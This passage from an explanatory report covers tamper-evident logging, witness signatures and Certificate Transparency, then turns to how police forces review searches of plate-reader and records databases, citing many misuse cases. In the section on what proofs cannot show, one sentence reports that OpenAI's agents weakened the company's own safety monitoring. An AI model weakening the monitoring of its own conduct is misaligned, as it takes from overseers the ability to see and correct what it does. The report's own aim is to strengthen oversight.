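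The operator must also be able to prove that entries have only been added to the end of the log. Suppose the inspector noted the root last week, when there were six entries. That root was the hash of H1234 and H56. Now there are eight entries, and the operator supplies H1234, H56 and H78 as a consistency proof. The inspector hashes H1234 with H56, which should give last week's root. Then she hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, and H1234 with H5678, which should give today's root. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order.

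Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach combined the two proofs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They assumed that the log's operator might be dishonest and that auditors would keep requesting proofs. For a log of 80 million events, they calculated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that the log contained one event, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes. If nobody ever requests a consistency proof, the operator can rewrite the log without being detected.

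Single entries and pairs of hashes need different prefixes before hashing, or a dishonest operator could pass off an internal hash as an entry. When the number of entries is odd, many programs duplicate the last one, which can give two different logs the same root. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) deals with this by signing the true number of entries along with the root.

The same structure can prove what was on a police watchlist without publishing the list. In London, the figure of 17,348 names kept recurring in 2026. If the force had built a Merkle tree from each list and published the root, anyone could have compared the roots to check whether somebody had reloaded an old file, without seeing any names. A reloaded file has the same root as before, while a newly built list has a different root because it gets new random numbers. A regulator investigating a complaint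 could then demand the list and check it against the published root.

This works only if someone keeps the list. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that if the contents are gone, the published fingerprint proves only that a log existed. Because of the 24-hour deletion rule, the Metropolitan Police would need to give an encrypted copy to someone else, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, before deleting their own.

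### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest operator can keep two logs. It shows the police force's own auditors the log that includes an improper search, because they might remember the search, and shows the regulator a log that omits it. Both logs have valid roots, and the operator's proofs are correct for each. Neither the auditors nor the regulator can detect this alone, but they would find it immediately if they compared roots.

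Outside witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an independent organisation that stores the latest root it has seen. When the operator produces a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof checks. Everyone else accepts a root only if it has signatures from, say, three of five witnesses. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so an operator keeping two logs would have to persuade at least one witness to sign conflicting histories. Requiring four signatures would raise that to three witnesses. Witnesses need very little storage and don't see any entries, so a police force could ask its regulator, a university and a neighbouring force to do it.

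Witnesses also make backdating detectable. Suppose a deputy searches for an ex-partner on Tuesday, hears about an inquiry on Friday, and adds an approval dated Tuesday. The root the witnesses signed on Tuesday night doesn't include the approval, and he can't change their copies.

The idea predates the current tools. Surety, an American timestamping company, has published hashes in the classified advertisements of the New York Times since the 1990s, so anyone trying to alter its records undetected would also have to alter the copies of the newspaper held in libraries.

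### Certificate Transparency

The best working example of such a log protects websites. A browser checks a site's identity using a certificate from a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created a false certificate for Google, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Google had no routine way to find out, because an authority could issue a certificate for any site without telling the owner.

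Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper described a remedy, *Certificate Transparency*, in 2013. Certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time. Site owners can search the logs for their own domain names. Since 2018, Google Chrome has refused new certificates without such promises.

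In September 2015, public certificate logs exposed misuse by insiders. Google found certificates for its own domain that it hadn't requested, which staff at Symantec, then a leading certificate authority, had issued as tests. Symantec dismissed the employees involved and first counted 23 test certificates. After a few minutes with the public logs, Google found more that Symantec's internal audit had missed. Symantec's next count added 164 for other people's domains.

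Two features of this system should carry over to AI systems. The browser enforces logging, so an unlogged certificate is useless, and the people with the strongest interest in finding a false entry can look for it. Shoppers and drivers can't search a confidential watchlist, so someone would have to search it for them. Browsers also never began comparing roots with each other on a large scale, which leaves a gap in the precedent. Chrome instead requires promises from logs that different companies run.

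### What the new designs cost

Speed is a weak reason to leave these protections out. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system takes about 48 microseconds per entry at the median and stores 512 bytes. They publish a fingerprint of each batch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. At 100 entries a batch and one entry a second, an intruder has at most 100 seconds to alter entries before the fingerprint is published. Publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries on one of the cheaper networks attached to Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the lower price, a police force that published a fingerprint every hour would pay about $20 a year.

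Most organisations don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that it is justified only when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary. A police force and its regulator can surely agree on one.

Writing each entry safely to disk takes longer than signing it. Beshane measured a prototype that could sign 27,193 entries a second when it left them in memory, where a power cut would erase them. When it waited for each entry to reach the disk, the rate fell to about 242 a second, and the typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Logging all 18,000 names on a freshly built London watchlist at that rate would take about 75 seconds. A bank that wanted to log every word of every conversation would have a harder choice between slower logging and the risk of losing entries in a power cut.

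Beshane's system also gives the user a signed receipt showing whether the log entry has reached the disk. A second officer who approves a list entry could keep the receipt, and if the record of that approval later disappeared from the log, the receipt would contradict the log.

These figures come from small prototypes that ran on single Apple computers, mostly with artificial workloads. Beshane also admits that the released code for an earlier version didn't reproduce its published speeds, so he rebuilt it. Buyers should ask vendors for the number of lost entries as well as the speed. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) measures both for its system, Nitro, because loggers can drop records when a machine is busy. An insider who can deliberately overload the machine might keep his own search out of the log.

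### What the mathematics cannot show

A valid proof shows that an entry hasn't changed since a witness signed the root, but not that the log is complete. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's own files, normally records in an audit log which files it used. In July 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman found that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log didn't mention the file. An employee could have read confidential documents this way before leaving for a competitor.

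Microsoft fixed the fault in August but decided not to notify customers, according to Korman's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025). Companies that had relied on those logs in an investigation therefore had no reason to doubt them. Korman added that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had reported the problem about a year earlier. A Merkle tree built on the Copilot log would have passed every check, because nobody had altered the log.

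Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals for this reason. AI agents, like people, can cause gaps. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring, ABC News reported.

The best remedy is to require logging before data can be used, as Chrome does with website certificates. Camera software can refuse to load a watchlist unless it comes with proof that its root is in the witnessed log, and a plate database can hold back results until the search record is safely on disk. An insider who skips the log then can't load the watchlist or see the search results. This fails if he can reach the data by another route, such as a backup copy or a direct connection to the database, so those routes need to be closed or logged separately. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in the sealed hardware described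 in the previous section, so that outsiders could check that nobody had replaced its software.

The log also doesn't show whether the reason entered for a search is true. If someone borrows a login, the entry proves which account made the search but not who was using it. Signing each entry with a personal hardware key makes borrowing harder, though colleagues can lend keys too.

When the abuser runs the log, the protection depends on outsiders. Beshane's design does not protect against an administrator who replaces the code, the keys, the log and the checking software together, or who restores an older, valid copy of everything. A witness with a later root would notice the restored copy. But if every witness answers to the same chief constable, they can all agree to discard the later root.

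The British Post Office's Horizon system shows the risk of relying on an organisation's assurances about its own records. Horizon, which Fujitsu built and supported, kept the accounts of thousands of branches from 1999. When it showed money missing, the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. For years the Post Office maintained that nobody outside a branch could alter its accounts. In December 2019 the High Court found, in *Bates v Post Office*, that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that some inserted transactions would have looked as though the subpostmaster had made them. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

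Many of the false shortfalls came from software faults, and support staff seem mostly to have used their access to repair errors. But a defendant couldn't show that an entry was not hers. Fujitsu protected its archived records with digital seals, which its staff described in evidence for prosecutions. The seals could show that a record hadn't changed since it reached the archive, but a transaction that was already false when it was sealed would still pass the check.

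If each branch had kept its own copy of a root at the end of every day, a subpostmaster could have shown that someone later altered a closed day's accounts. The copies wouldn't have exposed a transaction that support staff inserted under her name during the day. To expose that, she would have needed a signing key on her terminal that Fujitsu couldn't use, even though Fujitsu installed and maintained the terminal.

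## Reviewing the log

For about two years, nobody in the Norfolk, Virginia, police department opened the log of officers' searches of the city's 175 licence-plate readers. Soyfer and Frommer (2026), in *Opening Brief of Appellants*, report that officers ran more than 230,000 searches before anyone checked the log in May 2025. They are Institute for Justice lawyers representing two drivers who are suing the city, so they have a reason to make its oversight look poor, but they rely largely on the city's records and its officials' testimony.

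To review its log well, an organisation has to decide who reads it, how much they read, how they choose the entries, and what happens when an entry looks wrong.

### How much to read

A bank might change its assistant's system prompt a few times a month, so a reviewer can read every edit. Norfolk's officers ran roughly 315 searches a day. At that volume, reviewers usually check a random sample.

Suppose a reviewer picks a fraction f of all searches at random. Each improper search then has a chance of 1 − f of escaping. If an insider makes n improper searches, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance that the reviewer picks at least one is:

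1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A reviewer who checks a 1 per cent sample of the log has about a 5 per cent chance of picking at least one of five improper searches. With 179 improper searches, the number that Milwaukee prosecutors attribute to Josue Ayala, the chance is 83 per cent.

The reviewer also has to recognise the search as improper. Ayala typed "investigation" every time, and a single entry like that looks like thousands of others. If the reviewer recognises only a share r of the improper searches in the sample, f in the formula becomes f × r. When r is one in ten, the 83 per cent falls to about 16 per cent.

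| Share of searches sampled | 1 improper search | 5 | 20 | 179 | 179, if the reviewer recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 59% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 83% | 16% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | Over 99% | 59% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99% | 83% |

Because f and r appear only as a product, doubling the chance that a reviewer recognises misuse helps as much as doubling the sample, and may be cheaper. A reviewer who read every search but recognised only one improper search in ten would have a 41 per cent chance of catching someone who made five of them.

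The easiest way to improve recognition is to review each officer's searches together. A reviewer who sorted an officer's searches by number plate would easily notice 179 searches for two plates in two months. Each month, a police force could pick one in 12 of its officers at random and review their searches from the previous year. Each search would be covered by 12 monthly draws, so a reviewer would have a 65 per cent chance of seeing an improper one, however few searches the officer made. Reviewing officers in turn would raise that to 100 per cent, but an officer who had just been reviewed would know that the next review was a year away.

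A Norfolk official testified that checking whether officers' case numbers were real "would be entirely too time consuming". That is true of checking the whole log, since 230,000 entries at ten minutes each would have taken about 38,000 hours. Checking a 1 per cent sample would have taken less than four hours a week.

### Automated flags and their false alarms

Software can read every entry and flag the suspicious ones. Common rules flag repeated searches for one person or plate, searches at odd hours, and searches by officers who were off duty according to the roster. Flock, which supplied Norfolk's cameras, did not monitor searches this way when its representative testified. Its software would not have raised an alarm if somebody had used a Norfolk login from Fairbanks, Alaska. (Flock has since introduced a review tool, which has exposed officers in several forces.)

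All these patterns can have innocent explanations. Detectives follow the same car for weeks, and some work nights. In July 2025, Norfolk officers ran nearly 900 searches for one Mercedes whose driver had hit an officer while fleeing, according to WHRO's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. 'Why?' isn't always clear* (2026). A rule that flagged heavily searched plates would have put that car at the top of the list.

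Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a system has 140,000 users, close to the number of police officers in England and Wales, and 140 of them misuse it. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the misusers flags 126 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 139,860 users, that adds about 1,400 false flags, so only about one flag in 12 identifies a real misuser.

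If a force suspended everyone the software flagged, most of those suspended would be innocent. Reviewers also get used to clearing flags, and one who has cleared eleven in a row may check the twelfth less carefully.

Half of the flags would be correct only if the detector's error rate among innocent users fell from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, which would be hard to achieve with rules about night work and repeated searches. A second check is more practical, such as having a clerk look up whether the case file mentions the plate. If this check cleared 95 per cent of the flagged innocent users and mistakenly cleared 10 per cent of the flagged misusers, about 113 true flags and 70 false ones would remain. The second check has to use different evidence from the first, because two rules that both pick up night work will both flag the same night-shift detective.

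The result also depends on how common misuse is, which nobody knows because the only known cases are the ones somebody caught. If 1,400 of the 140,000 users were misusing the system, the same detector would produce 1,260 true flags and nearly 1,390 false ones, so almost half of the flags would be correct.

### What officers type as a reason

The three most common reasons in Norfolk's log were "cj", "stolen" and "inv", which accounted for nearly a third of the 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la". Another repeatedly entered "protestor identification". This is more worrying because a supervisor should have questioned that purpose, but nobody did, as no supervisor was reading the log.

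A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 limits the purposes for which police may search plate-reader data, and Norfolk now requires officers to enter a case or call number, the offence and a brief explanation. The entries have not improved much. WHRO analysed 200,000 searches by nearly 150 Virginia agencies from the law's first months and still found "CJ", "inv" and "T". Some of the officers looking for the Mercedes typed "123" or "NPD", their department's initials, even though they had a good reason for searching. Brad Lehmann, a criminal justice professor, told WHRO that vague entries might come from poor training or officers taking shortcuts with paperwork.

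He is probably right about most of them, and that makes misuse harder to spot. A reason helps a reviewer only if honest and dishonest users tend to type different things. The Wisconsin Examiner found that "investigation", the reason Ayala gave, was the most common in the state, with nearly 20,000 searches, and that some agencies had entered only a full stop.

A case number is more useful, as it is for watchlist entries, but only if somebody checks it. Nobody checks the numbers in Norfolk, so an invented one works as well as a real one.

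Reason fields are better at exposing people who don't think they are doing anything wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found that a Texas police department had run ten searches across 6,306 camera networks with "EMPLOYMENT" as the reason, apparently to vet job applicants. It also found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyping terms for Romani people, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Officers who knew the log would be read would probably have typed something else.

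### Britain drops the recorded reason

In 1986, a Home Office minister told Parliament that the Police National Computer, which holds criminal and vehicle records, had recently become able to record who made an enquiry and why (UK Parliament, *Police National Computer*). The *Data Protection Act 2018* made this a general duty, requiring police logs to establish the justification for looking up a person's data, the date and time, and, so far as possible, who did it.

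Parliament removed the requirement to log a justification in 2025. Section 82 of the new Act, headed *Logging of law enforcement processing*, deletes the words "justification for, and" from the duty and leaves the rest. According to the official notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), people who look up records improperly are unlikely to record an honest justification, and police systems struggle to capture one. Some older systems were off-the-shelf products with no place to enter one.

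The government also expected to save up to 1.5 million police hours, worth about £42.8 million a year, according to The Record. Computer Weekly links the saving to officers no longer typing justifications. If each justification takes ten seconds, 1.5 million hours would cover 540 million lookups. The national vehicle enquiry service handles about 52 million a year, so the estimate must include many other databases or assume much slower forms.

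Campaigners objected to dropping the recorded reason. Open Rights Group's *Police to get more data powers despite Sarah Everard records breach* cited the case of Sarah Everard, whom a serving Metropolitan Police officer murdered in 2021. The force initially identified 104 officers and staff who might have opened files on the investigation without a policing purpose, and more than two thirds of those cases required action. In *DUA Bill*, the group's Mariano delli Santi (2024) backed Lord Clement-Jones's amendment to keep the recorded reason, arguing that without it police use of data would be harder to trace.

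The Everard case is good evidence for keeping logs but weaker evidence for recording the reasons for access. Investigators presumably checked who had opened a file that few people needed to see. For that they needed names and times, which the law still requires logs to record. Statewatch's *UK law changes will make it harder to hold police to account* describes a West Yorkshire officer convicted of looking up people she knew, and suggests that system logs probably identified her. Names and times alone may have been enough in that case too.

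Even a false reason can be useful afterwards, because it commits the officer to one story. The government was right that a dishonest officer will type a dishonest reason, but prosecutors in Milwaukee could compare Ayala's "investigation" with the department's cases and allege that there was none. An officer who never gave a reason can say a year later that he has forgotten why he looked, which is hard to disprove because he may have run thousands of searches. According to the notes to the Act, police keep these logs partly for disciplinary hearings.

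Asking for reasons afterwards, for a sample of checks, takes less work, and British police forces have done it for years. Hertfordshire Constabulary drew a random sample of at least five Police National Computer checks a day and sent a form to whoever ran each one. Discover Leveson, an archive of evidence from a British inquiry into the press, holds a form of this kind from 2007. The form gave the officer 14 days to state the reason and attach evidence, and a line manager had to sign it.

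If checking a lookup takes ten minutes and a force checks 1 per cent of lookups, the average is six seconds per lookup, compared with ten seconds for typing a reason every time. The force also gets evidence that it can compare with other records. But for a busy force, five checks a day is far below 1 per cent, so a small number of improper searches would very likely go undetected, as the table above shows.

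Police forces may still record reasons under the new Act. The Law Enforcement Data Service, which is replacing the Police National Computer, logs the justification when a user passes data outside the system, according to the *LEDS Data Protection Impact Assessment*. EU law still requires police to record a justification for every lookup.

### The Hesse case

In August 2018, Seda Başay-Yıldız, a lawyer in Frankfurt, received a fax threatening to kill her small daughter. It gave the family's home address, which was not public, and was signed "NSU 2.0". The NSU was a neo-Nazi group that had murdered ten people, and Başay-Yıldız had represented the family of one victim.

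The police log showed that somebody had used a policewoman's login at a Frankfurt station to look her up shortly before the fax arrived. The policewoman's colleagues there could also use that login. Investigators found a chat group on the policewoman's phone in which officers had shared far-right messages. Other public figures received similar threats, and somebody had looked up several of them on police computers too.

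In 2022, a Frankfurt court convicted a Berlin man, who was not a police officer, of sending the threats. Prosecutors thought he had obtained personal details by phoning police stations and posing as an official. Başay-Yıldız doubted that this explained the search for her data. The log correctly recorded the time, place and account used for the search, but four years after the fax it was still unclear who had made the search or why.

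According to Hessischer Landtag's *Drucksache 20/11429* (2024), a government answer to the state parliament, the state of Hesse tightened its rules with measures that include stronger passwords, a password manager, and screens that lock when idle. Officers must also fill in certain fields for every query in POLAS, the police information system, and software picks a random sample of queries for checking.

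The log review reportedly samples one query in 200. If someone made ten improper queries in one sitting, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that any of them was picked. Such a check might well catch an officer who looked up an ex-partner every day for a year, but it would probably have missed the single session about a lawyer in Frankfurt. The locked screens and passwords deal more directly with what went wrong there.

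Besides the space for a reason, the British form has a box that would also have helped, which officers tick if they did not carry out the search. An officer who ticks it alerts the force that somebody else is using the account, while colleagues may still remember who was on shift. This works only for the searches in the sample, and only if the account's owner is honest.

### Who reviews, and what happens next

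A line manager knows which cases an officer is working on and can judge a search quickly. But the manager may be a friend of the officer, or may be the one misusing the system. Prosecutors and certification officials have alleged such misuse by police chiefs in Georgia and Kansas. A reviewer from outside the chain of command is harder to pressure but knows less about the work.

The Law Enforcement Data Service has both local auditors and a National Auditor who oversees them. Each organisation's auditors can see its logs but cannot edit any police data while they hold that role. The software also includes tools to "audit the auditor". Users cannot alter or delete the logs, which the system keeps for seven years. If a chief constable looked up an ex-wife, an auditor employed by the force might hesitate to report it, and the National Auditor would be more likely to do so.

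When a reviewer never finds misuse, there may be none to find, or the review may be missing it. In Northampton County, Virginia, one deputy ran more than 500 searches on more than 100 plates in about four months, giving reasons such as "suspicious activity" and "suspicious vehicle". The sheriff told WHRO that the reasons were too general but the searches were legitimate, since the deputy often worked on drug cases. He also said the office audits searches every month and had never referred a deputy for breaking the rules. Norfolk's police had found two cases of misuse by the time of the lawsuit, neither through an audit.

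An organisation can measure how good its reviewers are by staging misuse. A senior official could arrange 50 improper searches, using the plates of volunteers, and keep the list sealed. If the reviewer sees all 50 and questions five, r is about one in ten, and the organisation knows which column of the table applies to it. The staged searches have to resemble real misuse, with routine reasons and ordinary hours, or the test will overstate how often the reviewer questions improper searches.

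Reviewers also have to check searches before the underlying data is deleted. Norfolk now deletes plate reads after 21 days, in line with the Virginia law, so a reviewer doing a monthly audit may be unable to see what an officer saw in the older searches unless the log includes the results. An officer can also download plate reads and keep them past the limit, so downloads deserve at least as much attention as searches.

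When a search looks wrong, the reviewer should usually start by asking the officer for evidence to support it, because most flags will be false. If the officer has none, the case should go to investigators outside the officer's unit. The reviewer's decision should be recorded in the same tamper-evident log as the search. Otherwise a manager could clear a friend without anyone knowing that the search had been questioned.

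The person whose data the officer looked up should hear about it too, once telling them would not endanger an inquiry. In a stalking case, that person may be in danger, and they often know things a reviewer can't, such as whether the officer has been turning up outside their home.

### What American standards require

The FBI's *CJIS Security Policy* requires American agencies that use criminal justice information from the bureau's systems to review audit records every week for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, and to keep the records for at least a year. The FBI and state agencies also audit users of the data about every three years. Leaving the log unopened for two years would break the weekly rule, but the policy protects information such as criminal histories and the national file of stolen cars, and may not cover a city's own store of plate reads.

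NIST, the American standards institute, publishes a general catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. In it, NIST tells organisations to review their logs but lets them choose how often and what counts as unusual. For systems with more at stake, it adds automated analysis and restricts who can manage the logging. It also advises against letting the people who control access run the audit, which would rule out an administrator granting himself permission to search and then reviewing his own searches.

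Neither document sets a sample size or requires a reviewer to compare a stated reason with a case file. If the FBI's weekly rule did cover Norfolk's plate readers, the department could arguably satisfy it by having someone scroll through about 2,200 entries a week, hundreds of which would say "inv".

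## What the licence-plate reader cases show

Norfolk is one of about 7,000 American law enforcement agencies that use Flock's cameras. According to Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026), the company has always kept an audit record of every search. Its spokesperson Holly Beilin argues in The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* that nobody can change those records afterwards, so an officer who abuses the system can't hide it. This makes the network the largest recent test of whether a complete log deters insiders.

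### The network and the known cases

Flock has installed more than 120,000 cameras since 2017. They record about 20 billion plate scans a month, and the company counts 140,000 active users. Officers can often search other towns' and states' cameras as well as their own, and they don't need a warrant.

In August 2026, The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, in *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system, and the rest involved rival products. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. The newspaper had confirmed more than a dozen further cases by 13 August, according to its article *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse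 of its network*.

The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) listed 197 incidents by September. That total is higher partly because it includes wrongful stops and has a separate entry for each person, so DeKalb County, Georgia, which suspended eight employees, has eight entries.

Many of the incidents are less sinister than stalking. In Georgia, a Tift County deputy was demoted for looking himself up, and a Hall County deputy resigned after running ten searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told the Associated Press that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen such "curiosity searches", because officers had misused older police databases in the same way (Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*).

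### Braselton, Milwaukee, Lufkin and Shively

Michael Steffman was the police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta. After he and Marci Bakely broke up in late 2023, he kept texting her about where she had been, sometimes within minutes. She put up cameras at home and three times asked a mechanic to check her car for trackers. In July 2024 he told her that he had used a "Flock camera", called it a lapse in judgment and promised not to look again.

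The log later showed that Steffman had searched for Bakely's car hundreds of times over about 13 months, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Including searches for her daughter's car, the total was about 600. In August 2025 Bakely asked a judge for a restraining order. The judge refused because she had no evidence to support her allegations, and she couldn't get at the log because it was held by the department Steffman ran.

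The judge suggested that she complain to the sheriff, whose office passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation. Its agents arrested Steffman in November 2025. He died in April 2026, in what officials called a suicide, so no court tested the charges.

The police department in Capitola, California, also had records of some of his searches. Campaigners in California obtained Braselton's log through public records requests and picked out the three plates he had searched for most. They then found in Capitola's log that he had searched the town's cameras for one of those plates three times in early 2025. Capitola's police chief told Lookout (2025) that she had not known about the searches.

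According to Biometric Update's *Milwaukee cop's misuse of Flock ALPR undercuts case for facial recognition use*, the inquiry into Josue Ayala's 179 searches in Milwaukee began when a driver noticed in public records that someone had repeatedly searched for their plate. Ayala resigned hours before his first court appearance and pleaded not guilty.

Tehrangi Chapman, a Milwaukee police internal-affairs detective who was investigating another officer's misuse of Flock, now faces charges of his own. The criminal complaint alleges that he used Flock to watch someone and later admitted putting a GPS tracker on that person's car.

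In Lufkin, Texas, officer Zachary Klein faces 100 felony counts. The Institute for Justice puts the number of searches he allegedly ran on an ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances at over 10,000. *Police Officer Racks Up 100 Felony Counts Allegedly Using Flock Cameras* (King, 2026) reports that he tracked 11 people for over a year and that the case followed an audit by his department. Over one year, 10,000 searches would come to 27 a day, about a twelfth of the daily total for Norfolk's entire police force. Anyone who sorted Lufkin's log by officer in the first month would surely have noticed. The department has since switched off all its Flock cameras and put a second officer on leave.

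Klein's total may not be the highest. Money Talks News' *One of Nation's Most Prolific Flockers Sent to Prison for Misuse* (2026) reports that a Texas officer went to prison after running 25,000 unauthorised searches.

Asad Zahir, a police officer in Shively, Kentucky, allegedly ran 2,048 Flock searches from January through May for two cars registered to his ex-girlfriend, or nearly 14 a day, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Kentucky Officer Accused of Misusing Flock Cameras 2,000 Times* (2026). Flock's automatic review tool flagged the searches, but it launched in late April and was unavailable for most of that period. Police arrested Zahir in August, and the department is now changing its policy on the cameras, according to WDRB, a Louisville television station.

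### Who noticed

People outside the department found the misuse in Braselton and Milwaukee, and other cases have come to light the same way. On the day Brevard County, Florida, named Michael Fultz its Deputy of the Year, his ex-girlfriend sent the sheriff's office a long letter of complaint, according to 404 Media's *Florida Deputy of the Year Used Flock to Stalk Ex*. Investigators found his Flock searches while looking into the letter. After a reporter's inquiry, the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, fired a deputy who had searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years.

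Colleagues sometimes notice misuse but don't necessarily report it. In 2024 an officer in Orange City, Florida, saw a picture of Jarmarus Brown's ex-girlfriend's car on Brown's screen. The officer told Brown to stop because he could get in trouble, and Brown said he knew and would stop, according to a police affidavit in 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*. In San Francisco, an officer searched for his wife's stolen car and posted a picture of it on social media. An officer from a neighbouring force saw the post, and San Francisco police opened an investigation.

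The Georgia cases, by contrast, have come largely from audits. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes a police dispatch supervisor in Conyers who allegedly made more than 30 personal searches between April and July 2026. In Savannah, Flock's audit tool led to six dismissals.

| Place | Searches | How long they went on | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
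| Braselton, Georgia | About 600 | 13 months | The victim, after the chief told her |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 179 | About 2 months | A driver, in public records |
| Brevard County, Florida | Not stated | Not stated | The victim, whose complaint led police to the searches |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands | Several years | A reporter |
| Orange City, Florida | At least 108, for the plates of three people | Months | A colleague, who told him to stop |
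| Lufkin, Texas | More than 10,000 | Over a year | The department's audit |
| Shively, Kentucky | 2,048 | January to May | Flock's automatic review |
| Conyers, Georgia | More than 30 | April to July 2026 | An audit |

The Institute for Justice's most recent 84 entries date from July to September 2026. Audits uncovered about 30 of these cases, counting the Post's and Croft's reports on how the inquiries in Albany, Savannah and DeKalb County began. Complaints from ex-partners uncovered two and journalists another two, and most of the other entries don't include how the case was discovered. Audits tend to find several people at once, which helps to explain their large share. They also catch misuse that has no victim to report it, such as a deputy searching for himself.

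Victims mostly discover the abuse when the abuser wants them to know. Steffman kept texting Bakely about her movements. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the Post that abusers want to seem "omniscient and omnipotent". An officer who watches silently gives his target no reason to complain.

Even when victims complain, the authorities may not act. Alexandria Griffith, of Leechburg, Pennsylvania, received a text from her husband, a police officer, with a screenshot of her plate in a plate-reader search. She says that the police and the district attorney's office dismissed her warnings. Within days he confronted her with a gun at her parents' home, according to a police report whose account he disputes. He later pleaded guilty to stalking and official oppression.

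The website Have I Been Flocked? lets drivers check whether a plate appears in search logs that police forces have released under public records laws. It covers about 243 million searches and 4.7 million plates. Results include the reason the officer entered, but not where the cameras saw the car.

The site has large gaps. Few governments release their logs readily, and many redact them first. Flock's logs often contain shortened names, such as "K. Zac", so the site's volunteers have to work out the full names from public staff lists. Months or years can pass before a search appears on the site, so it can confirm a suspicion about past searches but can't warn a woman that somebody is currently following her.

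### The safeguards Flock added

Flock left most decisions about safeguards to its customers until 2026. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Forbes in 2025 that he didn't think it was the company's job to "police the police". The Post's investigation and the arrests around the same time seem to have changed his mind.

| Date | Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A case number for each search | Optional, then compulsory by the end of 2026 |
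| December 2025 | An offence type from a drop-down menu | Compulsory |
| April 2026 | Audit Assistance, which flags unusual searches to an administrator | Optional, then compulsory by the end of 2026 |
| August 2026 | A second proof of identity at login | Compulsory |
| Announced August 2026 | Automatic lockout after abnormal searches | Still in development in late September |

About a quarter of agencies had turned on Audit Assistance by the time of the Post's investigation, and just over a third had by 13 August. That day, Langley announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026) that all police customers would have to use it and enter case numbers by the end of the year. An officer can skip the case number in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review.

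News reports soon said, prematurely, that the review tool was already compulsory. Flock's chief legal officer repeated the year-end deadline for case numbers in a September letter to Senator Josh Hawley, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason*. Agencies therefore still had a few weeks to comply in early December.

The change will be large for some of them. A campaign group obtained the police log in Joplin, Missouri, and found that fewer than 3 per cent of searches were linked to a criminal case and 85 per cent had a one-word justification.

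It is harder to say whether the numbers will deter anyone, because officers have got round the earlier controls. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) describes a filter that Flock introduced in 2025 to block searches that state law forbids. Officers found they could get past it by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe". After the drop-down menu was introduced, many chose "other", according to an Electronic Frontier Foundation analysis in TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches*.

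The ACLU's blog argues that requiring case numbers only makes an ineffective measure mandatory. But ACLU policy analyst Jay Stanley had told the Post that they should be standard, because they make "lying harder and detection easier" in a department managed well enough to care. The two positions are compatible, since many departments, like Norfolk's, may never check the numbers. Langley has also come to accept the idea. "They're right," he told the BBC of his critics, in an interview that the Electronic Frontier Foundation quotes in *Too Little, Too Late*.

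Flock says that results from agencies that already required case numbers were "promising", but Langley's announcement includes no figures. A useful comparison would measure searches or confirmed misuse per officer before and after an agency turned on the requirement. Flock told Hawley that it does not keep "a single consolidated count of confirmed customer misuse", because its customers decide what counts as misuse.

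The review tool has a further weakness in small towns, where the administrator who receives the alerts may be the police chief. If Braselton had used it, the alert about Steffman might have gone to Steffman himself. Langley told the Post that he hoped mayors and city managers would push for regular audits or supervision by outside police forces.

Some police departments have gone further than Flock. After prosecutors charged a former officer in Katy, Texas, with stalking, the Katy police department limited searches to officers with an investigative role. It audits a random sample of officers every month and all officers every quarter, according to a statement in Fox 26 Houston's *Former Katy police officer charged with stalking, misuse of official information*.

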